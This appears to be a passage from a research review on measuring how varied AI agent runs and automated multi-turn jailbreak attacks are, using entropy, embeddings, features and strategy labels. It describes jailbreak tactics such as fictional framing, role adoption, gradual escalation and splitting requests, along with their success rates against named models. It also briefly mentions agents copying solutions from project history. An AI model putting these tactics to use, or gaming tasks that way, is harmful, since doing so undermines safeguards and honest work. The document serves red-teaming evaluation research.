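Lindenbauer and colleagues tested a related method for keeping an agent's context short, which replaces every observation older than ten steps with a brief placeholder. With the strongest coding model they tried, it cut the cost per task from $1.29 to $0.61, and the agent solved 54.8 percent of tasks, compared with 53.4 percent with the full history. The agent could evidently work without its old observations, but it had already read and acted on them. The method also suits embedding poorly because the last ten results would stay at full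 length and dominate the vector. Shortening all the results in the same way would avoid this.

Summarising in stages covers the whole run, but each stage loses details. Sumers and colleagues summarise each interaction, which can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long, in a few hundred tokens, and then summarise the summaries. They found the second stage harder to check because it draws broader conclusions.

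The arrangement of the summarising stages also affects how much detail each step keeps. The method that Lindenbauer and colleagues tested merges 21 steps at a time into a running summary and leaves the latest ten unsummarised. In a run of 250 steps, the opening steps would be summarised 11 times and some later ones only once. The summary would probably be vaguest about the opening, so attacks that begin differently could look alike. Cutting the run into equal segments, summarising each one once and then combining the results treats every step the same way.

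Some harnesses summarise part of a run before a tester sees it, a process called compaction. Min and colleagues wrote their phrases using only the text before the first compaction. That is reasonable for identifying a session's subject, but it discards everything the agent did afterwards. In a long attack that escalates slowly, the discarded part could include the harmful action.

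## Describing agent runs without embedding their text

An agent's tool calls are already structured data, so a tester can compare runs without embedding any text. The simplest way is to count how often the agent follows each path. Other methods reduce a run to a short list of numbers, or use the probabilities that a model gives to possible actions. All of these methods except the one based on probabilities require someone to decide beforehand which differences matter.

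### Entropy over action sequences

Arigbabu (2026), in *Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior*, proposes trajectory entropy as a measure of how varied an agent's paths are. Write each run as a sequence of action names, such as "search, read, answer", and let pₛ be the share of runs that follow sequence s. Then

H = −Σ pₛ log₂ pₛ

If seven of ten runs follow one path and three follow another, the entropy is 0.88 bits. If all ten follow different paths, the entropy is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the effective number of paths, which is 1.8 in the first case and 10 in the second. This number equals the Vendi score when two runs have similarity 1 if they follow the same path and 0 otherwise.

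An entropy score means little without the rule for naming actions, because the same runs can score low under one rule and high under another. Suppose seven of ten runs search, read a page and answer, the other three also run some code, and no two runs word their search query the same way. The entropy is 0.88 bits if the tester records only the names of the tools and 3.32 bits if the tester also records the arguments.

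In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026), six models each attempted 19 office-style tasks ten times, for 1,140 runs. Ten runs of a task produced an average of 1.6 to 3.3 distinct sequences of tool names, depending on the model. The entropy of k sequences can't exceed log₂ k, so average entropy was at most about 0.7 bits for the most repetitive models and 1.7 bits for the most varied one. The agents' final answers matched word for word less than 5 percent of the time, so entropy over complete transcripts would be close to the ten-run maximum of 3.32 bits on most tasks.

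On a scale where 1 means identical, tool sequences had an average similarity of 0.87 and arguments 0.69. This probably exaggerates the difference, because Yagubyan compared tool sequences by edit distance but arguments by step number, which penalises a one-step delay more heavily.

Variation in arguments had no significant relation to success, and much of it was trivial, such as "Alice" and "alice" in a search that ignores capitals. This supports leaving arguments out when measuring ordinary office work, but less strongly in safety testing, where an email to a colleague and an email to a stranger may differ only in an argument. Tool names can also be too coarse. If an agent does everything through a command line, reading a file and deleting it have the same tool name. A more specific name, such as "delete a backup", would distinguish them.

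Arigbabu ran three planning tasks once each in two agent frameworks, LangChain and Google's Agent Development Kit. Both had a trajectory entropy of 0, because the software had translated every run into the same five planning steps before the entropy was calculated. As Arigbabu points out, this isn't evidence that the two systems behave identically.

Entropy also counts a slightly changed path as a new one. If N, F and R are action names, the four example conversations are all different sequences, so their entropy is 2 bits, the maximum, even though D is only a delayed copy of A. Merging consecutive repeats gives A and D the same sequence and lowers the entropy to 1.5 bits. Edit distance between the sequences of names works better for long runs, where exact matches are rare.

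*Align While Search* (2025) uses a simpler measure, the number of distinct action sequences divided by the number of runs. A GPT-4o-mini agent looking for objects in simulated homes scored only 0.21, although the layout and the object's location changed every time. The paper's own method scored 0.5. Scores can only be compared when the number of runs is the same. An agent that only ever uses five action sequences can score up to 0.5 over ten runs but no more than 0.05 over 100.

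*GraphACM* (2026) shows where runs separate, which none of these scores does. It merges equivalent states from repeated runs into one node of a graph, then compares the actions the agent took from each node. Runs that separate can be compared again once they return to the same state. The tester needs a rule for deciding which states are equivalent, which is much like deciding how to name actions.

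### Twelve numbers for a coding run

Banerjee and Raichura (2026), in *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents*, describe each run of a coding agent with 12 structural features:

- the number of steps, and the average and maximum length of a message
- the shares of steps that search for files, view them, edit them, run tests or contain errors
- the entropy of the messages, the share that are distinct, and the longest series of identical ones
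- how often the type of action changes from one step to the next

All 12 numbers stay the same if the steps happen in reverse order, so conversations A and B would get the same description. The features also overlap. If no message repeats, the entropy of n messages is log n, which depends only on the length of the run.

Banerjee and Raichura don't compare these numbers directly. Their method works like this:

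1. Train a classifier to predict from the 12 features whether a run solved its task.
2. Use SHAP, a method for explaining predictions, to calculate how much each feature raised or lowered the prediction for each run. These contributions, added to a fixed baseline, give the predicted log-odds of success.
3. Treat the 12 contributions as the run's vector, and average the cosine similarity over all pairs of runs.

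A high average means a system behaves consistently, so the average measures the opposite of diversity. The data were 9,191 runs on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems. The within-task column covers only tasks with at least three runs and leaves out GPT-4o, which had only four such tasks.

| System | Success rate | Similarity across all tasks | Similarity within a task |
|---|---|---|---|
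| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43% | 0.833 | 0.807 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 38% | 0.766 | 0.564 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 0.814 | – |
| Llama 405B | 26% | 0.071 | 0.348 |
| Llama 70B | 17% | 0.065 | 0.305 |
| Llama 8B | 15% | 0.086 | 0.319 |

The Llama agents look far more varied than the others only when the comparison uses the contributions. When Banerjee and Raichura compared the standardised features themselves, all six systems scored between 0.28 and 0.54, and the Llama agents no longer stood out.

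Contributions can distort the distances between runs. Suppose the classifier adds 0.5 to the prediction for runs of up to 30 steps and subtracts 0.5 for longer ones, while a second feature always adds 0.1. Runs of 30 and 31 steps then have the vectors (0.5, 0.1) and (−0.5, 0.1), with a cosine similarity of −0.92, while runs of 5 and 30 steps have identical vectors.

Precog-RM has the same drawback, because its training on outcomes also pulls successful runs together. The classifier also wasn't very accurate (AUROC 0.690). The standardised features are a safer choice for measuring diversity because they don't depend on the outcome.

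Banerjee and Raichura acknowledge that the features can't show whether an agent formed the right hypothesis or made relevant edits. Opening a source file and opening a file of passwords both count as viewing a file.

### Descriptors chosen for the task

Fu and colleagues let the user choose which features describe a run. Their training method, TJPO, starts from a descriptor, a short list of numbers that records one aspect of the run. They used TJPO to make an agent vary the places it visits. They tested four descriptors in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle.

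| Environment | Descriptor | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Action type | Share of actions of each of 15 types, such as "go to" or "open" |
| ALFWorld | Location | Share of moves to each place |
| Sokoban | Direction | Share of each pair of consecutive moves, such as up then left |
| Sokoban | Coverage | Share of time on each square of a 7 × 7 grid |

One ALFWorld task, putting a spray bottle in a cabinet, shows how the location descriptor works. After ordinary training, seven of eight runs went to the countertop, the dresser and the cabinet, and the eighth went to the toilet instead of the dresser. After training with TJPO, four runs went via the countertop and toilet, three went straight to the toilet, and one went via the dresser.

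Swapping the dresser for the toilet changes two location shares by a third each, so the straight-line distance between those two routes is 0.47. The average distance over all 28 pairs of runs is 0.118 after ordinary training and 0.318 after TJPO. The entropy over routes rises from 0.54 to 1.41 bits. But under the action-type descriptor, the distance between the dresser route and the route by the countertop and toilet is 0, because they contain the same types of action.

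Training an agent to vary its behaviour takes one extra step. The underlying algorithm runs each task several times and rewards a run for doing better than the group's average. Adding the group's diversity score to every run's reward would have no effect, because subtracting the average removes it again. TJPO therefore gives each run its own credit, which is its average distance to the other runs:

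cᵢ = [1/(G − 1)] Σ d(zᵢ, zⱼ)

The sum is over the other G − 1 runs in the group, and zᵢ is the descriptor of run i. If seven of eight runs are identical and the eighth is at distance 1 from them, the eighth gets a credit of 1 and each of the others gets 0.14. The average credit, 0.25, is the group's mean pairwise distance. Training standardises the credits, multiplies them by a chosen weight and adds them to the usual learning signal.

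The table gives results for ALFWorld, with distances measured only between successful runs.

| Training | Success | Action-type distance | Location distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.6% | 0.050 | 0.086 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty on reusing words | 90.8% | 0.046 | 0.090 |
| TJPO with action types | 86.8% | 0.078 | 0.100 |
| TJPO with locations | 90.5% | 0.060 | 0.132 |

Each descriptor increased its own kind of diversity most. In Sokoban, TJPO raised the direction distance from 0.015 to 0.068 and the coverage distance from 0.009 to 0.052. The penalty on reusing words, applied only when the trained agent generated text, barely changed what the agent did. This is weak evidence that more varied wording doesn't bring more varied behaviour.

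Failed runs also receive the credit, which may explain some of the drop in success when it was used with action types. Song and colleagues saw a similar but larger drop when they rewarded variety in failed attacks. Fu and colleagues also tried a credit based on a determinant, which is close to zero when any two runs in a group are nearly identical. Used with action types, this credit roughly doubled the corresponding diversity score without lowering success. But each result comes from a single training run, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

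An agent could raise its location score by making pointless detours, but this doesn't seem to have happened. Successful runs averaged 9.2 steps after ordinary training, 9.7 with the location version in the table, and 8.1 with a higher diversity weight. The variety also helped when agents were told to avoid certain places. On 15 tasks with known alternative solutions, the agent trained with the higher weight completed the task and obeyed this instruction in 85.4 percent of runs, compared with 77.1 percent after ordinary training.

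### Placing agents by their action probabilities

Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Behavior Maps*, compare agents by how likely each one would be to take actions that other agents have already taken. An agent here means a model together with its harness. The method works like this:

1. Collect a set of reference runs. The main experiment used 500 ALFWorld runs with 10,388 steps, produced by two models.
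2. Give another model the history before each recorded action, and calculate the log-probability that it would take that action.
3. Subtract the model's average log-probability, so that its general level of confidence doesn't count.
4. Use the resulting 10,388 numbers as the agent's position on the map, and measure the distance between positions.

Suppose three recorded actions have log-probabilities of −1, −2 and −3 under one model and −2, −3 and −4 under another. Subtracting each model's average gives (1, 0, −1) for both, so the distance between them is 0. A third model, with log-probabilities of −3, −2 and −1, reverses the order from most to least likely. Subtracting its average gives (−1, 0, 1), which is 1.63 from the other two when the distance is divided by the square root of the number of steps.

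The map has one point per agent, not one per run, because a single run is a list of actions and contains no probabilities for the actions in the reference runs. Ten runs from one agent share a position whether they are identical or all different, so the map can't measure how varied they are. It could help a tester choose several attackers that behave differently, if the reference runs resemble the attacks.

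To check the map's distances, Fujikawa and colleagues ran eight models and measured how much their distributions of runs differed. The map's distances ranked the 28 pairs of models in almost the same order as the measured differences, with a rank correlation of 0.95, but were typically too large by a factor of 7.5.

They then placed 100 models on the map and checked whether neighbours behaved alike. In ALFWorld, a model's action sequences were 0.88 standard deviations closer to those of its five nearest neighbours on the map than to those of the remaining models. The gap was 0.40 for the five models closest in size and 0.65 for the five with the closest success rates. On BFCL, a function-calling benchmark, the gap for map neighbours was only 0.26, no larger than for models from the same family.

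The similarity in behaviour disappeared by about the thirtieth neighbour, and Fujikawa and colleagues don't claim that longer distances show how different two agents are. This is a problem for a mean pairwise distance, which would mostly average long distances in a varied set. The method also needs the probability of a given action, which many commercial models don't provide.

### How much of the variation comes from the model

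Testers often pool runs from several tasks, harnesses or models into one set. In the largest study of such data, *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) collected 345,667 public runs and analysed 27,803 of them, covering 80 models, 50 harnesses and 12 types of task. They calculated 318 features for each run, of which 211 describe actions, such as how often planning follows evaluation, and 107 describe the agent's use of words.

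Zhao and colleagues estimated the effects of task type and harness on each feature and subtracted them, but they don't report how large these effects were, so we can't tell from the study whether tasks, harnesses or models matter most. Only 79 features passed the study's tests for being stable, consistent across tasks and different enough between models. Among these, the model accounted for 10 to 36 percent of the remaining variation in action features and up to 49 percent in word features.

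These shares can be turned into distances. If the model accounts for a share r of a feature's variation, then on average

squared difference between models = squared difference within a model / (1 − r)

With r between 0.10 and 0.36, two runs by different models differ only 11 to 56 percent more than two runs by the same model. The gap would be even smaller for most of the features that failed the tests. Adding a second model to a test set may therefore increase the variety of actions less than a tester expects. However, some of the variation within a model comes from differences between tasks of the same type, not from randomness between repeated runs.

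The action features are also noisy. A language model labelled the steps, and its labels agreed only weakly with a person's on a sample of 56 (kappa of 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). It found planning in 22 of those steps, while the person found it in 11. The labels come from what the agent writes, so a model may seem to plan less than it does if its developer hides its reasoning.

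Pooling different tasks can make a repetitive agent look varied, as pooling intents does for attackers. Suppose one agent does the same thing every time it attempts a given task, while another's behaviour has a variance of 1 within each task. For both agents, average behaviour has a variance of 1 between tasks. The table is based on ten runs of each of ten tasks.

| Agent | Mean squared difference within a task | Mean squared difference over all pairs |
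|---|---|---|
| Identical runs on each task | 0 | 1.82 |
| Varied runs on each task | 2 | 3.82 |

When runs are pooled across tasks, the agent that never varies scores almost as high as the varied agent does within a task. Banerjee and Raichura found a similar effect in real data from Llama agents, whose runs were much less alike across tasks than within them.

Harnesses can probably inflate a pooled score too. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) tested three models in three harnesses on 100 SWE-bench tasks. Changing the harness reversed the ranking of two models in six of nine comparisons. That experiment measured success instead of behaviour, but Fujikawa and colleagues found that adding a harness component, such as a planning step, changes an agent's position on their map.

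It is therefore better to measure diversity among runs that share a task and a harness, and then average the results. A tester who also wants to know how much diversity comes from using several models can report the distance between models separately.

### Choosing between features and text embeddings

Features are easier to interpret than embeddings. If a location score rises, the tester can look up which places the agent started visiting, while a rise in embedding distance could come from almost anything in the text. Features also avoid truncation, and they aren't dominated by long tool results unless the designer includes their length as a feature.

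Leaving out the text also removes the model's writing style. How often a model used the word "we" was the most model-specific feature that passed Zhao and colleagues' tests. Text embeddings of runs from several models probably reflect such habits, so part of the runs' diversity score would come from style.

Counting tool calls takes almost no compute, but some other methods without embeddings take a lot. Zhao and colleagues needed a language model to label 947,383 steps, and the map requires every model to process every reference run.

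The main disadvantage of features is that they leave out anything the designer didn't think of. Zhong and colleagues embedded summaries of agents' actions and discovered agents copying solutions from a project's history. A list of tool names would probably have shown only routine commands. Embeddings often give too little weight to this kind of difference in behavior, but nobody has to predict the difference beforehand.

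A tester can use embeddings to find differences that a set of features misses. The most useful runs to read are pairs with nearly identical features but very different embeddings. If the difference is only in the wording or the tool output, the features can stay as they are. If one agent asked for permission before deleting a file and the other didn't, the tester should add a feature for that and calculate the score again.

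## Whether the scores detect different escalation paths

A tester who reports a high diversity score for multi-turn attacks usually wants to show that the attacks work up to their request in different ways. The score shows this only if it responds to differences in escalation and not mainly to something else. Several recent papers come close to testing this, but they measure attack success, named strategies or topics instead of escalation.

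### What counts as an escalation path

An escalation path is the sequence of steps a conversation takes from its opening to the harmful request. Two paths can differ in four ways. The examples use conversations A (neutral question, framing, request), B (A's turns in reverse order) and D (A with a second neutral question).

| Part of the path | What it describes | Example of a difference |
|---|---|---|
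| Opening | The attacker's first step | A opens with a neutral question, B with the request |
| Order | The sequence of steps | A sets up the framing before the request, B after it |
| Pace | The share of the conversation that each step takes up | Neutral questions make up a third of A and half of D |
| Response to refusal | What the attacker does after the target refuses | Repeat the request, or go back to the framing first |

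Measuring pace as a share keeps it separate from length. If every step of A took two messages instead of one, the conversation would be twice as long but have the same pace.

Attacks can follow the same path even if they differ in topic, wording or outcome. An attack that seeks a scam script can take the same steps as one that seeks a false news story, and so can two paraphrases of one attack. Outcomes can differ even when the messages are identical. Song and colleagues generated CoFiBreak's attacks against Llama 3.1 8B and then sent the same messages to other models. On AdvBench, first attempts succeeded for 82.7 percent of intents against Llama, 27.9 percent against Claude Opus 4.6 and 3.8 percent against GPT-5-mini.

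The attacker's response to a refusal is the easiest part of an escalation path to lose. Suppose the target refuses the request in A. One attacker repeats it (N, F, R, R), while another returns to the fictional framing first (N, F, R, F, R). The time-warping distance between these attacks is 0.20. But some attack programs delete refused exchanges from the record. That leaves N, F, R and N, F, F, R, and the distance falls to 0. In *PsychoPass*, for example, the attacker could retry up to two refused messages per conversation, and the record contains only the final version.

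Some attackers don't react to refusals. CoFiBreak writes all its messages before the target answers any of them, so its high diversity scores can't reflect variety in how it reacts to refusals.

### The argument from a high score to varied paths

Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. The set of attacks has a high diversity score.
2. The score is high because the conversations differ in content, not because they differ in length or because the encoder distorts them.
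3. The content differs in approach, not only in topic or wording.
4. The approaches differ in their opening, order, pace or response to refusal.

If all four are true, the attacks escalate in different ways. The first is a measurement, and the others need evidence of their own.

Embeddings change more when an attack's intent changes than when its strategy does, so differences in content often don't reflect differences in approach. Even attacks with the same intent can move between subjects while using the same tactic.

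Attacks with different personas can follow the same escalation steps, so a different approach doesn't always mean a different path. A tester might still reasonably value varied personas, since a target may trust a teacher more than a journalist.

A low diversity score doesn't rule out varied paths either, because a plain average of the turn embeddings gives a conversation and the same turns in reverse order identical vectors.

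### How much length can explain

The best evidence about length comes from *PsychoPass*, which treats a conversation as a path through embedding space. If v₁, …, v_N are the embeddings of its messages in order, then

path length L = Σ ‖vᵢ₊₁ − vᵢ‖

displacement D = ‖v_N − v₁‖

directness = D / L

Directness is close to 1 when the conversation heads straight for its endpoint. For the attacker's turns in the four example conversations, the values are:

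| Conversation | Path length | Displacement | Directness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (neutral, framing, request) | 2.83 | 1.41 | 0.5 |
| B (A in reverse) | 2.83 | 1.41 | 0.5 |
| C (neutral, neutral, request) | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1 |
| D (A with one turn of delay) | 2.83 | 1.41 | 0.5 |

These features handle a delay well, since A and D get the same values and C stands apart. But they miss the reversal.

The method also calculates features that depend on time, such as the longest run of steps over which a coordinate never rises. These could separate A from B if the program kept them for each dimension of the embedding, but it keeps only their mean, maximum, minimum and standard deviation across dimensions. B is A with the directions for N and R swapped, and swapping directions doesn't change those statistics, so A and B still get identical features. Real messages are less symmetrical, so a real reversal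 would probably change the features at least slightly.

The data were 7,525 Crescendo attacks on four target models. Each attack could last up to eight exchanges, which the paper calls turns, and 69.6 percent succeeded. Two simple classifiers predicted from the features whether an attack had succeeded, with a nearly perfect AUROC of 0.991.

Almost all of this accuracy came from conversation length. The attacker stops when it succeeds, after 3.3 exchanges on average, while a failed attack always uses all eight. Predicting success whenever a conversation ends early would therefore be right nearly every time. Removing the number of exchanges from the features did not change accuracy, because longer conversations also have longer paths, and path length became the most important feature.

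To remove this advantage, the researchers cut every conversation to its first six exchanges, which left 2,926 conversations. The AUROC fell to between 0.653 and 0.700, depending on the encoder and classifier.

They also estimated how much of the original performance came from length. If the features follow normal distributions, an AUROC can be converted into the distance between successful and failed attacks in standard deviations:

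d = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.991 gives a distance of 3.35, and 0.700 gives 0.74. If length and shape contribute independently, their squared distances add up, so length accounts for 1 − (0.74/3.35)², or about 95 percent, of the total squared distance.

That percentage is only a rough guide, because the two AUROCs come from different sets of attacks. The original set had about 5,240 successful attacks, while the second test had only about 640 among its 2,926 conversations. Cutting to six exchanges kept every failure but only the slow successes, about one in eight. Shape might matter either more or less in the quick successes that the second test left out.

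The same problem can affect a diversity score. Suppose two attacks are identical for three exchanges, then one succeeds and stops while the other continues to the eighth. If every step between messages has length 1, their path lengths are 5 and 15. A score based on path length would count them as very different, although the shorter attack is the beginning of the longer one.

*PsychoPass* recommends reporting results with and without equalizing lengths, and using the gap to judge how serious the problem is. The same comparison is useful for diversity scores, which a tester could calculate on full conversations and again on only their first few turns. If one attacker scores higher than another only on full conversations, this may be because its conversations vary more in length, although real differences late in the attacks would have the same effect.

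### Predicting success is a different task

An AUROC of 0.65 to 0.70 on conversations of equal length suggests that a path's shape contains some information about its outcome, but it doesn't show that the features can distinguish escalation paths. If A and C both succeed, a perfect predictor of success gives them the same output, even though one relies on fiction and the other doesn't.

The experiment also couldn't have tested this, because every attack used Crescendo. Crescendo attacks can still follow different paths, since the attacker improvises, but nobody labelled those paths. The paper leaves open whether the results apply to other attack methods.

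Some of the remaining signal may come from the targets instead of the attacks. Success rates across the four target models ranged from 48 percent for gpt-oss-120b to 81 percent for Qwen 2.5 7B, and the features cover the targets' replies as well as the attacker's messages. A classifier could therefore predict success better than chance by identifying the target from how its replies move through embedding space, without detecting anything about escalation. Testing each target separately would rule this out.

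The choice of encoder is another reason for caution. One encoder weighted words by how rare they were, and the other was a large neural model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B. Their accuracy in predicting success differed by only about 0.03. However, the most reliable features were long declines in a coordinate and the timing of unusually low values with word weights, and path length with the neural encoder. Two encoders can therefore predict success about equally well and still produce different similarities between attacks, and a diversity score depends on those similarities.

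### Labelling strategies turn by turn

Labeling the attacker's strategy at each turn is a more direct way to study escalation. Song and colleagues label strategies one way to train CoFiBreak and another way to evaluate it.

During training, a language model reads all the attacker's messages and labels each one with the strategies it uses, out of seven that include role-play, logical tricks and appeals to authority. A message can have several labels or none, and the model must support each label with a quotation from that message. The program then represents each attack by the share of its labels that belongs to each strategy. An attack's reward is higher if it uses strategies that are rare among other successful attacks on the same intent.

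These proportions ignore the order of the strategies and the length of the attack. Song and colleagues give the example of a five-turn attack that opens with strategy 1 and uses strategy 2 for the other four turns, for proportions of 0.2 and 0.8. The proportions would be the same if strategy 1 came in any other turn, or if a ten-turn attack used strategy 1 twice and strategy 2 eight times. The reward therefore can't encourage the attacker to vary the order of its strategies or the length of its attacks.

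The labels are in order until the program adds them up, so a tester could avoid losing their order by keeping the sequence and comparing attacks by edit distance. Turning 1, 2, 2, 2, 2 into 2, 2, 2, 2, 1 takes one deletion and one insertion out of a possible ten operations, which gives a distance of 0.2 instead of 0. The tester would also need a rule for turns with several labels or none.

Keeping the order wouldn't be enough with these labels, because one of the seven strategies is "gradual escalation". An attack that moves from history to technical detail could get the same label at the same turns as one that moves from a story to a set of instructions. Comparing paths requires labels for the kinds of step within an escalation.

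### Counting distinct strategies

For the evaluation, Song and colleagues used a separate, much finer list of 397 strategies. An encoder finds the 20 entries closest to each attacker message, and a language model picks the ones that apply, again with a quotation as evidence. Each strategy counts once per successful conversation, however many turns use it.

An attacker that succeeds more often has more chances to show a new strategy, so comparing raw totals would be unfair. Song and colleagues corrected for this with rarefaction, a method from ecology:

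1. Put an attacker's successful attacks in random order.
2. Count how many distinct strategies have appeared after one attack, after two, and so on.
3. Repeat this with 80 random orders and average the counts.
4. Compare attackers at the same number of successful attacks.

By the time CoFiBreak matched SEMA's number of successes on HarmBench, it had used 1.9 times as many strategies as SEMA against GPT-5-mini, 1.6 times as many against Claude Opus 4.6 and 2.0 times as many against Gemini 3.1 Pro.

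Most of the gap between CoFiBreak and SEMA must come from CoFiBreak varying its strategies more from one conversation to the next. Putting more strategies into each conversation seems to explain only a small part of it, since CoFiBreak's conversations contained 15 percent more strategies on average than SEMA's (3.07 versus 2.67).

The labels are better evidence of varied tactics than an embedding score, because each has a name and a quotation that a person can check. They also show that fictional framing was the most common successful strategy against GPT-5-mini, while step-by-step requests for instructions were the most common against the other two models. An attacker that used only one of these strategies could make a target look much safer than it is.

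Like the proportions, the count is limited as evidence of varied paths because it pools the labels across turns and discards their order. A reversed copy of an attack would not raise the count. Some labels in the list also describe what the attacker asks for rather than how the conversation gets there. For example, one label covers asking where to obtain prohibited goods, as opposed to how to make them, so two attacks with the same escalation could differ on that label.

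The count also depends on how finely the list divides strategies. Song and colleagues used all 397 entries without merging similar ones. With the full list, CoFiBreak had more strategies per conversation than TROJail (3.07 against 2.91). When they merged the list into 30 groups, TROJail had more (2.21 against 2.07). This comparison is of variety within conversations, but merging could also change how the methods rank on variety between conversations.

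By both strategy count and embedding score, the largest difference is CoFiBreak's wide lead over SEMA. The top attacker differs between the two measures. Song and colleagues report that CoFiBreak covered more strategies than every other attacker they labelled, while TROJail is ahead by embedding score on HarmBench with the intent removed, but its lead (0.3655 against 0.3633) is too small to be much of a disagreement.

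SEMA has the lowest embedding score of the multi-turn attackers on HarmBench, yet it uses more strategies per conversation than X-Teaming (2.67 against 1.56). SEMA may be repeating an elaborate script, while X-Teaming changes the persona and setting around a simpler one. If so, both are repetitive, but the embedding score would reveal this only for SEMA and the strategy count only for X-Teaming.

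### Do automated attacks follow the same few paths?

*MUSE* (Yan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) argues that biases in pretrained language models tend to keep automated attacks on similar paths, so some of a target's weaknesses go undiscovered. This is plausible, because Tava's training runs showed that an attacker rewarded for success loses much of its variety, although that study measured the spread of embeddings and not paths. But *MUSE* supports the claim only with citations, and its experiments don't measure how similar the paths are.

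Their remedy is to search a tree of possible conversations. At each turn, the attacker chooses among three kinds of move: bringing in a related subject, breaking the request into harmless-looking parts, or adopting a role that makes the question seem legitimate. The program favours moves that have worked before and gives a bonus to those it has rarely tried. The bonus doesn't depend on whether the resulting conversation is different, so two branches with different names can still lead to nearly the same messages.

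The attacks succeeded on 37.8 percent of HarmBench intents on average across five targets, compared with 20.9 percent for ActorAttack. Removing any one kind of move lowered the success rate against Llama 3 8B from 35.8 percent to between 29.1 and 30.7 percent. This suggests that the moves complement each other, since some intents seem to need a particular one. Part of the drop could also be simply because the search has fewer options.

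None of these results shows that earlier attacks followed similar paths or that the new ones follow varied paths. The method also makes the paths more alike, because after each exchange the program sends the target the original harmful question to test whether it will now answer. Every successful path therefore ends with the same explicit request, and the attacks can differ only in what comes before it.

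*MT-JailBench* seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that one fixed strategy can be enough. In its experiment, Crescendo's and X-Teaming's message generators followed the same rules for retrying and revising messages, and each ran up to 15 times on HarmBench's 159 intents. Crescendo used the same strategy in every run, while X-Teaming used a different written strategy each time. Crescendo's success rate rose faster, but both reached similar levels by the end.

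Those results measure success, and repetition alone can raise cumulative success. If an attacker follows the same path every time, and the target's randomness gives each run a 20 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 15 runs is 1 − 0.8¹⁵, or about 96 percent. Crescendo's conversations probably varied, but we can't tell how much from the success curves.

The paper also compares the attacker's messages directly, at the same turn in different runs. Higher similarity means less variety.

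| Generator | Target | Similarity at first turn | Average over all turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | Llama 3 70B | 0.784 | 0.784 |
| X-Teaming | Llama 3 70B | 0.756 | 0.784 |
| Crescendo | GPT-4o | 0.811 | 0.815 |
| X-Teaming | GPT-4o | 0.772 | 0.809 |

X-Teaming's written strategies produced more varied openings, but most of that advantage disappeared over the rest of the conversation, which is evidence that a varied opening doesn't guarantee a varied path. *MT-JailBench* suggests that the conversations may converge on the harmful request itself. However, comparing embeddings turn by turn doesn't show whether the later messages converged in subject, tactics or both. The comparison also uses only the final version of each message, which leaves out how the attacker revised its wording after a refusal.

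The word "diversity" can also refer to something else entirely. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MultiBreak*, present a benchmark of 10,389 multi-turn attacks on 2,665 intents. Their diversity score sorts the attacks into 26 topics, such as cybercrime or medical advice, and measures how evenly they are spread:

diversity = −(1 / log 26) Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of attacks on topic i. MultiBreak scores 0.942, and four earlier benchmarks score between 0.680 and 0.843.

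One script applied equally to all 26 topics would score 1, while 26 different escalation paths on one topic would score 0. RedQueen, the lowest-scoring benchmark, applies 40 conversation templates to 1,400 intents, and the *MultiBreak* paper criticises it for producing many similar conversations. Its low score comes from its uneven distribution of topics, not from that similarity. If its topics were evenly distributed, it would score 1 with the same 40 templates.

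The human checks in these studies don't show whether the scores detect different escalation paths, because the reviewers didn't judge whether two attacks escalated in the same way. Three annotators for Yan and colleagues judged whether 500 replies were safe, and reviewers of a MultiBreak sample judged whether the attacks had drawn out harmful answers. The DialFork and ConDynS studies compared conversations with a known or intended structure, but these were service dialogues and debates rather than attacks.

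### A test with planted paths

A direct test would use conversations whose escalation paths are known because someone planned them. DialFork's controlled construction is a useful precedent, but this test would have to vary path, topic and length independently. It could work like this:

1. Choose two versions of each part of the path: two openings, two orders for the later steps, two paces and two responses to refusal. Combining them gives 16 paths.
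2. Write each path for five topics, at lengths of four, eight and twelve attacker turns, in two different wordings. This gives 480 conversations.
3. Have the target refuse once at a planned point in every conversation, and keep the refusal in the record.
4. Calculate the distances between conversations with each method.
5. Check whether the distances follow the path more closely than the topic or the length.

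The test can use harmless conversations. The target could be told to keep a harmless secret, such as the ending of a story or an ingredient in a recipe, and the attacker could try to extract it. Each kind of secret would be a topic. This would make the test safe to publish, though a few real attacks should follow to confirm that the results carry over.

Groups of three conversations, like those in the ConDynS test, would make the results easy to interpret. The first, the anchor, can be any conversation. The second has the same path but a different topic, length and wording. The third has the anchor's topic and length but differs from it in one part of the path. A method should put the anchor closer to the second conversation than to the third. With 400 groups for each part of the path, the margin of error would be about 5 percentage points. Reporting the four parts separately would show,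 for example, that a method detects a changed opening but not a changed response to refusal.

This would be a hard test for embeddings. In Song and colleagues' single messages, changing the strategy changed similarity by 0.07 to 0.13. If changing a step has the same effect, reversing conversation A would add only about 0.05 to 0.09 to the average distance at each turn, because it changes two of the three turns. Keeping the same path but changing the intent would add 0.28 to 0.37, so a turn-by-turn comparison would fail this test nearly every time unless the tester first removed the information about intent.

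A distance measure that works well on pairs might still produce a poor diversity score, so the test should also cover whole sets. In one series of sets, the number of distinct paths would rise from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and 16 while the mix of topics and lengths stays fixed, and the score should rise too. A second series would use a single path while the number of topics rises from one to five, and a third would use a single path while the number of different lengths rises from one to five. The score should stay level in both. A score that rises in all three series measures variety of some kind, but it isn't evidence of varied escalation.

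People should judge the same groups of three without knowing how they were constructed. If people can't tell two paces apart, it would be unreasonable to expect a score to distinguish them. Their answers could also be compared with the trajectory scores, which would supply the missing check against human judgements of escalation.

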